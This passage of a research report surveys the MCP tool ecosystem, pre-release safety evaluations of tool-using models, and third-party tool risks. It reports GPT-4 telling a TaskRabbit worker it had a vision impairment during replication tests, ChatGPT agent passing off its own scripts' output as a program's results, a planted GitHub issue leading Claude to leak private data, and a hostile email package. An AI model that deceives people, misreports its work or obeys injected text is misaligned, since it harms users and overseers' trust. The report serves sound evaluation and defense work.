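They then discarded empty placeholders, copies that nobody had developed further, unmodified templates and abandoned projects. That left 8,060 servers, so more than half of those listed were invalid or of low value. On MCP Market, which seemed to be growing fastest, 26% passed. In a manual check of 500 entries, the automatic filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

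The study has some inconsistencies, but they don't make the marketplaces' own totals a reliable measure of working servers. Its totals vary slightly from passage to passage, although the valid share is below half in every version. It also describes 21.9% of the valid servers as inactive for over a year, even though MCP was less than a year old and the study's filter was supposed to remove inactive projects. Some of the repositories may have begun as other projects.

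Later evidence from the official MCP Registry supports the same conclusion. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 servers chosen at random from those that users install as NPM packages. Only 195 started and completed MCP's opening handshake. Another 53 needed credentials, which a real user might have had, and 150 failed. Afsar tried each server once and repaired nothing, so some of the failures may have been temporary.

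Servers on the open internet can also appear and disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses worldwide in May 2026, but its own searches in July confirmed only about 640 active servers. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round, 193 were missing from the next, three days later.

Counts of projects on GitHub are much higher. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub for any project related to MCP, including applications that only use servers, and kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. The number of new projects peaked in April 2025 and reached a higher peak in March 2026. The apparent decline after March may be partly an effect of the method, because the researchers collected the data in June, when the newest projects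 had had little time to earn stars or contributors.

The table compares these counts, along with one from Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*.

| Date of data | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Distinct servers on six marketplaces | 16,950 |
| July to September 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Those that passed the filter | 8,060 |
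| February 2026 | AISI | Public servers with clearly described tools | 19,388 |
| June 2026 | Chidambaram and colleagues | GitHub projects related to MCP | 148,919 |
| June 2026 | Chidambaram and colleagues | Those that passed the filter | 33,319 |
| 14 July 2026 | Afsar | Servers in the official registry | 16,548 |
| August 2026 | Kraishan | Servers in the official registry | 21,643 |
| 22 August 2026 | Afsar | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 |

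Only the last three rows measure the same thing. Between Afsar's two dates, the registry grew by 46% in 39 days, or about 195 servers a day. That rate could easily account for the gap between the two August figures. But some of the new entries may be older servers, because developers can register a server long after releasing it.

Afsar's two counts show that download figures miss a growing share of servers. Remote-only servers rose from 42.6% of the registry in July to 49.7% by late August, when they outnumbered servers that users could only install. People can connect to a remote server without downloading anything, so counts based on NPM and PyPI miss them. AISI's share of action tools describes installed servers and may not hold for the connections that ordinary users make through ChatGPT or Claude.

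### A few servers get most of the attention

O'Reilly (2025) examined 2,874 servers listed on the marketplace PulseMCP in September 2025. Ten of them had 45.7% of the sample's GitHub stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Two of the ten, Browser Use and Playwright, let a model operate a web browser. O'Reilly links their popularity to missing or tightly restricted APIs.

Stars are only a rough measure of use, because people give them to projects they admire or want to remember, and a star applies to a whole repository, which may contain much more than an MCP server. However, downloads in AISI's data were similarly concentrated. The top 1% of the servers it matched on NPM, 13 in all, accounted for 79% of downloads there, and the top 1% on PyPI accounted for 43%. AgentMarketIndex's December 2026 ranking, *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, attributes about 65% of measured installations to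 ten listings.

Because of this concentration, misclassifying one popular server could noticeably change AISI's percentages. It also means that the number of published tools overstates the variety in use. The ten most popular servers are a better guide to what models could typically access in 2025 than the next thousand are.

O'Reilly also found that the most popular servers in nearly every category could both read and write. The exceptions were finance and database search, where read-only access was common. This is compatible with AISI's finding about finance because O'Reilly looked at which servers attracted stars in 2025, whereas AISI counted the tools developers had published by early 2026. Many of the new payment servers may have had few users.

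### Access on offer and access granted

Publishing a calendar server doesn't give any model access to anyone's calendar, and installing it usually doesn't either without credentials. Counts of servers and tools therefore measure how much access is available, and downloads measure interest in it. A successful call shows that a model had access to something at that moment, so the figures from ChatGPT, Resend and Railway are the best evidence of access granted.

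The 98-fold rise in calls could have come from many more people connecting their accounts, the same people using their connections much more, or both. Railway's count of daily users is less ambiguous, but it covers only one company over one month. None of the three figures separates calls that read data from calls that change it.

Another approach is to look at what developers have set up. *MCP-Eco* (2026) searches public code for settings files that name the MCP servers a project uses, and links those servers to the projects. Such a file is better evidence of real access to a server than a catalogue listing, though it may be left over from an experiment.

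In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% let people switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% asked for approval before running a tool. NextChat, for example, logged each call but ran it without asking. So in most of these applications, turning a tool on allows the model to use it without further approval. The sample leaves out products whose code isn't public and counts a small project the same as one with a million users, so the share of people whose assistant asks first could be quite different.

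People very likely granted models much more access in 2026 than in 2025. SDK downloads, ChatGPT's calls and the providers' own figures all rose steeply, and no single measurement flaw would explain all three. The size of the increase is unknown, and it may be very different from the 36-fold growth in published tools, because many of those tools don't work or have hardly any users.

Counting tools also gives each one the same weight, whether it looks up the weather or controls a browser logged in to the user's bank. One installation of Playwright can give a model access to more than hundreds of narrow tools combined. A better measure would cover how many accounts people have connected, which permissions they gave, and how often they turned off approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that run assistants are best placed to collect those numbers.

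## What safety evaluations of these models had covered

The supply of tools grew so quickly that it is tempting to assume nobody tested what models could do with them. That is only partly true, because evaluators can test new access in four ways:

- They can give the model generic tools, such as a command line and a browser, and measure what it can do with them.
- They can test an interface as a product, for example by attacking a browser agent with prompt injections.
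- They can review each integration, as OpenAI did before adding a plugin to its store.
- They can test several integrations together, as a user might combine them.

Evaluators tested GPT-4, Claude's computer use and ChatGPT agent before release, either with generic tools, as products, or both. Developers published far less about individual integrations and very little about combinations of them.

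### GPT-4 and the first plugins

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card that describes pre-release tests with tools. OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety research group. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help.

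The team placed GPT-4 in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, given a cloud server, a small budget and an account with a language model API, could make money, set up more copies of itself and become harder to stop. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. In one exercise, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

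ARC found these versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves. During the test, the model could run commands, spend money and contact strangers. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer prompts and was better at solving problems. The system card states that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement.

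In ARC Evals' later study, by Kinniment and colleagues, the release version completed a few more tasks than the early version did in nearly the same scaffold. This didn't change the conclusion, because the best of the four agents completed only four of the 12 tasks. Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these models close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning.

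They noted that their results set no upper bound on risk, partly because people might build "custom tooling or plugins" to help models use their services. Such tools might have prevented some of the failures in their own runs. One agent, asked for the BBC's ten most-read articles, returned the first articles on the page. A news plugin could have supplied the right list. In the phishing task, an agent got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's sign-up page, which an integration with a hosting account would have avoided. But the same agent had already researched the wrong person and built an unconvincing copy of a login page, and access to a web host would not have fixed either mistake.

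In another test described in the system card, a tester had GPT-4 use five tools together: a search of scientific papers, a molecule database, a web search, a planner that proposed modified compounds, and a check of what a chemical catalogue sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found similar compounds that the tester could buy. OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The tester then ordered one of the chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the supplier had recognised the tester's affiliation or made a mistake.

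Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and one of the testers, gave a more alarming account to the Financial Times. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the roughly 50 experts OpenAI had hired. White had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a nerve agent. He connected the model to "plug-ins" that provided scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to have the compound made. White probably also ran the test described in the system card, since the tools are so similar. Both tests took place before OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, so these "plug-ins" were tools attached for the test rather than products from the store.

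According to Murgia, the findings let OpenAI prevent such results before the public release. This supports testing models with tools early, since questions alone might not have revealed that GPT-4 could go from an idea to finding a supplier. However, the later block on such answers depended on the model's training and OpenAI's filters, not on the model lacking tools.

OpenAI tested the plugins separately and reported in its announcement that internal and external testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more of what plugins were doing. The announcement doesn't list the plugins tested, the number of attempts or how often they succeeded.

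OpenAI's testers had found the general problem, but the safeguards didn't stop Rehberger's attack two months later. The testers couldn't have tried WebPilot with Zapier before the launch, because WebPilot wasn't among the first twelve plugins.

Several testers told Murgia that they worried about what would happen after their work ended. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, contrasted the "frozen" system they had tested with one that had internet access. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked what would happen if a chatbot could reach someone's bank account or send the police to their house, and called for much more robust evaluations before chatbots gain such abilities. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, argued that testing has to continue because systems behave differently in real use. OpenAI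 answered that it had tested plugins before launch and would keep updating GPT-4.

OpenAI continued to test new models with generic tools. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, when it had "relevant tooling", completed some steps of autonomous replication tasks but failed all 100 trials. In one task, the model had access to a Microsoft Azure account and had to set up an open-source language model there. The result is evidence about GPT-4o's ability to plan and carry out long tasks, but not about how it would treat text from the MCP servers that developers could connect a year later.

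### Anthropic's assessment of computer use

Anthropic assessed the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets AI Safety Levels that require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. It concluded that the model, "including its new computer use skill", remained at Level 2, so it needed no stronger safety and security measures than Anthropic already had.

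Anthropic reasoned that computer use mainly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, rather than greatly increasing those skills. It therefore worried more about present-day harms than about catastrophic ones. Its safety teams were particularly concerned about prompt injection. With US elections two weeks away, Anthropic also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

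According to the model's AI Agent Index entry, the US and UK government institutes tested it before release, and METR assessed it independently. Their work covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. The evaluators reported results but gave no opinion on whether the model was safe to release.

Anthropic said it released computer use early to find problems while its models needed only Level 2 safeguards. It expected future models to need Level 3 or 4 safeguards and recognised that computer use might make their risks worse, so it preferred not to add computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

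This is a good reason if the developer learns from the early release and reassesses each later model. Anthropic's prompt-injection work on its Chrome extension is an example of such learning. But once an interface exists, developers build products around it, and a stronger model can then control the same computers with little extra work. The Level 2 finding, which predates MCP, covered Claude as it was in October 2024, but not its far more skilled successors, such as Claude Fable 5.

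### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers both a new model, from the same family as OpenAI's o3, and the product around it. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but chose the classification as a precaution because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together take a model past it.

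Fortune (2025) noted that this was the first OpenAI product to receive the classification, and said this meant the model could provide such help. OpenAI's own finding was weaker, and the test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models tested but below the median expert.

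The agent's clearest gains came from searching and combining sources. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent better than o3 on tasks where this helped, and about as good where it made little difference. On ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. Still, SecureBio thought the ability to gather and analyse many sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be especially useful to a malicious actor.

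Seven other biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They found it close to expert level on knowledge questions but weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. The hosted system also appeared to change while SecureBio was testing it. Instead of running long sequences of searches and code, it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's.

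OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about producing two dangerous biological agents. The participants, who were trained in science or engineering but not biology, used either ordinary search engines or ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, average scores were 44.7% with search engines and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent. For the other, they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. A smaller effect remains possible, and the study doesn't show what novices could do with the model if they got past its safeguards.

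For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model a Linux system with common hacking tools and more than 100 challenges. The model did about as well as o3, and in two simulated networks it never reached the attacker's goal unless it was given part of the solution. OpenAI placed it below its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, so that models couldn't look up published solutions. This measures skill better but removes a tool that the product has and a real attacker would use. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as lower bounds.

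The product tests covered the agent's mistakes and attacks on it. The agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test and before 91% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The table shows how often it resisted prompt injections in its visual browser, compared with the o3 version of Operator.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
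|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a web page | 95% | 89% |
| Sending out private data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Fetching private data from elsewhere, then sending it out | 67% | 75% |

The test cases were deliberately difficult, and the figures exclude the monitors, confirmations and other safeguards around the model, so they don't mean that a third of real attacks would succeed. But the agent did worse than its predecessor in tests of both kinds of data theft, and OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could do more damage than before because the agent had more tools at once.

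In the attack in the last row, as in Rehberger's, one source supplies the instruction and another supplies the private data. OpenAI therefore tested a dangerous pattern of combined access. The system card doesn't give separate results for individual connections, such as Google Drive, or for particular pairs.

### What the developers of 30 agents published

ChatGPT agent's documentation is unusually thorough. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they chose general-purpose products that required no programming skills, could make several tool calls on their own, and showed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. The sample had 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

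Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the study counts only two.) The study found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Yet 20 agents supported MCP, so their users could connect them to thousands of outside tools.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Only the same four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. Perplexity's Comet browser was one of the most autonomous products in the sample, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it, though Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but not how the firm tested them or what it found.

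These figures measure what companies published, and a company may have tested its agent without saying so. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The sample also favours large companies and popular products, so it can't show how much testing smaller developers do.

Most of the 30 agents ran on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, whose makers publish system cards. A business that buys an agent can therefore usually find safety results for the underlying model, but is much less likely to find them for the product, with its particular tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure such buyers.

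In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a "widening gap" between deployment and safety evaluation. The Index shows a wide gap at the end of 2025, but it is weak evidence that the gap was growing, because the researchers substantially changed their selection criteria after the previous edition.

### Tests with tools in 2026

By 2026, the largest developers routinely tested new models as agents. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes safety tests of coding and computer use, and reports the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. The later card for Mythos 5.1 adds a test of whether the model would run an influence campaign on its own. Anthropic also tested that model on claude.ai and found that the product's safety instructions improved its handling of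 harmful requests.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers prompt injection and behaviour in browsing and workplace settings. OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore doesn't depend on which tools a particular customer has connected, and OpenAI strengthened its protections on the assumption that someone would have the right tools.

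These tests evaluated types of access that models had in 2026, such as a browser, a code editor, or a workplace with mail and documents. They do not cover the thousands of individual MCP servers that strangers have written, or the sets of servers that each user assembles.

### Why combinations escape testing

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. For *n* tools, it is

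*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

A user with 20 tools has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. The 21,643 servers in Kraishan's count of the official MCP registry form

21,643 × 21,642 ÷ 2 = 234,198,903 pairs.

Testing the pairs one after another, at one minute each, would take about 445 years. The backlog would also grow, because each new server forms a pair with every existing one. At the registry's summer growth of about 195 servers a day, about 4.2 million new pairs appeared daily.

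Testing every pair of tools wouldn't be enough either. The chemistry test combined five tools, and the result depended on using several of them in sequence to find a compound, modify it, and check whether anyone sold the new version. No pair of those tools could have done all three steps. Twenty tools form 1,140 sets of three and more than a million sets of two or more. Many servers offer several tools, so counting pairs of servers understates the number of tool combinations.

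Most combinations of tools are irrelevant to safety. A weather service and a unit converter are unlikely to be dangerous together, and nobody will connect all 21,643 servers. Evaluators can cut the number of combinations to test much further by testing kinds of tools instead of individual ones, and they can run many tests in parallel.

For data theft, evaluators could sort tools by which of Willison's three conditions they meet: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A tool either meets each condition or doesn't, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of tool and 36 pairs of kinds, including pairs of the same kind. Evaluators could test several examples of each pair instead of all 234 million pairs of individual tools. It would be better still for a host to refuse to let one session combine all three properties without the user's approval. Such a rule would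 have required approval for using WebPilot with Zapier, even if nobody had tested them together.

This approach depends on classifying the tools correctly. The makers of Superhuman's mail assistant, for example, overlooked a way to send data out. A server's own description may also be wrong or out of date. The three questions cover only data theft, so they wouldn't have identified the danger in the chemistry tools, which came from what the model could work out and order with them.

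### Where generic tools can stand in for specific ones

Evaluators can reasonably argue that they don't need to try every tool if they give the model a few powerful ones that can do most of the same things. A model with a command line and internet access can reach many of the services that MCP servers connect. If it can't carry out a cyberattack with that access, one more server probably won't change the result. Because so many products use the same few models, evaluators can also test each model thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but argue that evaluations should still cover the tools in use.

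The reply works best when a model crosses a danger threshold in testing. OpenAI doesn't need to examine each plugin to know that GPT-6 Astra requires strong cybersecurity safeguards, because the model has already shown the dangerous ability and adding more tools can't make that finding obsolete.

When a model stays below the threshold, the reply holds only if the generic tools were a fair substitute for purpose-built ones. In 2023 they often weren't, because models used browsers so poorly that a purpose-built tool could help a great deal. Generic tools are a better substitute now. The models tested on OSWorld 2.0 rarely failed at clicking or typing, so for ordinary software a special integration probably helps them less than it helped GPT-4. How much a tool could still change a model's results depends partly on how close the model was to the threshold.

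A command line can't replace every specific tool. It doesn't provide a company's private data, a funded bank account or laboratory equipment, and it may not be enough to get specialised software running. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein-design program, the agent couldn't install or run it, wrote its own replacement scripts, and falsely presented their output as results from the program. The test didn't measure what the agent could have done if someone had connected a working copy.

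Tests with generic tools don't reliably predict how a model will behave with real accounts. A model may use a command line very well and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Evaluators can test for this with a simulated mailbox instead of trying every mail service, but the test has to include private data, hostile text and the ability to send email. The result applies only to the permissions and approval settings in the simulation. A user who connects the same mailbox but turns off confirmations has a different configuration, which only someone who knows about that choice can test.

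## Third-party tools: who checks them and how they change

A model's maker can test the model with a simulated mailbox, but an outside developer often writes the mail tool that people later connect, and can change it at any time. The user, the user's employer and the operator of the directory that lists the tool can all check it. They look at different things, though, and the tool can pass all their checks without anyone having tested what a model might do with it.

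### Who looks at what

Tool reviewers mostly look for malware and policy breaches. A malware check searches the code for hostile behaviour, such as copying passwords to a stranger's server. A policy review compares what the tool does with its description and a list of banned uses. A safety evaluation would connect the tool to a model and measure what harm the two could do together. The calendar server from the earlier example could pass a malware check and a policy review, since it works exactly as described, but neither would show whether a model follows an instruction that a stranger has put in an event title.

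OpenAI and Anthropic could do all of this because they both make models and run tool directories. But they test their models mainly with tools they choose themselves, and they review outside tools to check that they follow policy and work as described.

An employer can decide which tools its staff may use. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can add "connectors" (Anthropic's name for integrations), and employees then link their own accounts. In ChatGPT, business administrators set the defaults for when apps must ask permission. An employer knows which of its data a tool would access, but can rarely inspect the code of a server that another company runs.

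Users usually have to judge a tool by its name, its description and the permissions it requests. In June 2026, OpenAI added settings to ChatGPT that let users decide how often connected apps request approval before acting. Users can also bypass the directories. Anyone with a server's web address can add it to Claude as a custom connector. Anthropic has not reviewed these connectors, according to its *Connector verification*.

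### The open registry and two reviewed directories

The official MCP Registry verifies who publishes a server but not what the server does. A developer must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, so only the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example`. The registry stores a record that points to the server's package or address. It leaves code scanning to package libraries such as NPM and to the marketplaces that draw on the registry. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened the registry in preview, describing the entries as self-reported and inviting community members to flag malicious ones.

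The maintainers of the MCP Registry advise users in their moderation policy to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. They evidently miss some servers that don't work, since many in Afsar's random sample failed to start.

OpenAI asks for much more, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. Developers verify their identity, prove that they control the server's domain and supply a demo account if the plugin needs a login. They also write five test cases that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. In OpenAI's sample for a note-taking plugin, one of the negative cases is a request to transfer $100. These cases come closest to a safety evaluation, but the plugin's developer writes them, and they test whether the plugin keeps to its purpose, not whether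 hostile text could make it act against the user.

Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. According to its review criteria, Anthropic may then pick especially useful connectors for a "Verified" label, and reviewers try every tool in those connectors. Anthropic describes Verified connectors as reviewed for quality and security, but also warns in its directory guide that verification "isn't a security audit".

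Some of the rules address problems from the plugin era. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with other tools. OpenAI's *Apps SDK* guidelines forbid descriptions that encourage the model to use an app more broadly than the user intended, which would rule out the 2023 description in which Expedia claimed every travel query. Both companies also ban tools that transfer money, so many of the payment servers AISI counted would have to reach users some other way.

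The registry and the directories differ most in how they handle changes after listing.

| Change | Open MCP Registry | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's description or inputs | Doesn't record them | Keeps the old definition until the new one passes automated checks | Lets developers change them at any time, with ongoing reviews |
| The server's address | Allows a new host under the same name | Requires a new plugin for a new host | Leaves existing connections on the old address |

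OpenAI scans the tools of published servers daily and compares them with the definitions it has approved. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, it keeps the definitions but not a copy of the server's code, so a change to the code alone reaches users without review. Anthropic doesn't run outside developers' servers either, and advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave.

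### Weaknesses in the registry's servers

In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the whole open registry, which contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, and obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers. A program searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness and flagged at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of the servers it scanned.

Many of the flags were wrong. Kraishan checked a sample of 294 by hand and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 56%. Precision varied from 17% for one kind of weakness to 93% for another, so Kraishan corrected each rate separately. For example, the program flagged 9.57% of servers as open to the network without authentication, and 30 of the 42 such flags in the sample were real:

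9.57% × 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 6.8%.

| Weakness | Severity | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | High | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Passes on the caller's credentials | High | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| May run an attacker's text as a command | High | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | High | 0% | Not applicable |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | Medium | 1.33% | 0.95% |
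| Relies on other packages without fixing their versions | Low | 2.96% | 2.75% |

The corrected high-severity rates add up to about 7.6% of scanned servers. Nearly all of that comes from careless settings, such as accepting connections from any website. Kraishan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although security researchers have discussed that attack more than any other specific to MCP. The patterns could detect only obvious wording, so the scan may have missed disguised instructions.

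Popularity is a poor guide to a server's safety. GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity flags, at 7.5% before correction, but the highest rate, 18.6%, was in the second-least popular tenth rather than the least popular.

The 7.6% is a rough estimate. Kraishan is the study's only author, and one person labelled the sample, so agreement between labellers couldn't be measured. Each precision figure rests on only 42 flags. The program never ran a server, so it can't show that an attacker could exploit a weakness. A third of the registry had no code to scan. Missed problems seem less common than false flags, since a check of 120 unflagged files found real problems in two.

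### Changes under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. A total of 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host but kept the same name.

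Most of these changes are probably less serious than the word "silent" suggests. The count includes every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had changed their description. Kraishan also thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. How many users a move affects depends on their software. An application that saved the old address may keep using it, while one that looks the name up again will go to the new host.

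Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity flag. Kraishan suggests that less careful developers may be more likely both to make silent changes and to build servers with serious weaknesses. If so, frequent changes could be an easy-to-check warning sign, though they don't cause the weaknesses.

Most servers change slowly. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed. If each change had affected a different server, the share changed within 30 days would have been

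1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%.

Bharti found that only 11.9% of servers changed, because the same ones kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Bharti's 11.9% is much lower than Kraishan's 51.1% because it includes servers that never published a second version and covers only 30 days.

Neither study could detect whether the tools themselves had changed. A registry record contains the server's name, version and location, and a description of up to 100 characters. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because an application gets those from the server with a `tools/list` request. Kraishan recommends that the registry store every version of the tool definitions.

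Even that would miss a change in the code behind a definition. If the calendar company made `create_event` send a copy of each event to an advertiser, only someone able to inspect the code or the data leaving the server would notice.

### When trusted tools leak data

Tools can also leak data when nobody has changed them. The risk arises when an assistant combines what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted 149 MCP servers with a tool that reads private data, 121 with one that brings in outside text, and 89 with one that can send data over the network. Only two servers had all three, so the trifecta usually arises only when an assistant is connected to several servers.

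In mid-2025, 80.9% of the 341 MCP applications that Guo and colleagues examined could connect to only one server. But a single server's tools can reach both public and private material, as GitHub's do. Developers keep code on GitHub in public or private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could exploit this through GitHub's official MCP server. They set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and posted instructions for the model in an issue on the public one. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request, a proposed change to the code that anyone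 could read. The information included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

The server had no bug, and each tool worked as described. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, identified all three parts of the trifecta in this one integration. A malware or policy review of the server would have found nothing wrong, but testing a model that used the server with both public and private repositories could have revealed the problem.

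### A server that turned hostile

The package postmark-mcp was used in a real theft, not a demonstration. Postmark, which sends email on behalf of other businesses, had published code for its own MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied that code and released it on NPM under the same name. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

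A separate malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that the package became malicious in that version. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on NPM. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove it from machines where it was already installed.

Nobody knows how much email the package copied. Koi guessed that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 total downloads before removal. That total probably includes automated downloads and downloads of the harmless versions, so the number of victims may be much smaller than Koi's guess.

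The census findings, the GitHub demonstration and the postmark-mcp theft are mostly security failures of ordinary scale. Unprotected servers and impostor packages were problems in software long before language models, and the damage is usually limited to the people and companies that use the affected tool. The theft didn't depend on a model with dangerous skills, since the model sent the emails it was supposed to send and the server copied them.

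### Remedies and their costs

Pinning means fixing a tool to a known version. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft. An application can also save a hash, or fingerprint, of each tool definition and alert the user if the definition changes. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reported in March 2026 that current applications gave no such alert. But neither a pinned version nor a matching hash guarantees the same behaviour. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and the responses of seven tools changed even though their versions were pinned. A pinned server may still rely on an outside service that changes, or install newer versions of other packages.

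Chen and colleagues propose checking behaviour instead. Their system records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then repeats a random selection of those inputs later and compares the results. In a trial with an AI agent, this cut the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 out of 16 to nine, without reducing how many tasks the agent completed. Two altered tools always passed because none of the test inputs triggered the change. The method also can't detect a server that gives the right response while secretly copying data, as postmark-mcp did. It also requires extra calls, which is awkward when each call sends an email or books a table.

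Pinning also leaves users with old software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that by the latest version of the servers it studied, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and removed another 22.1%. Someone who stays on an old version may miss security fixes or lose access when the service behind it changes. Users can't pin the code of a remote server. In the same study, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

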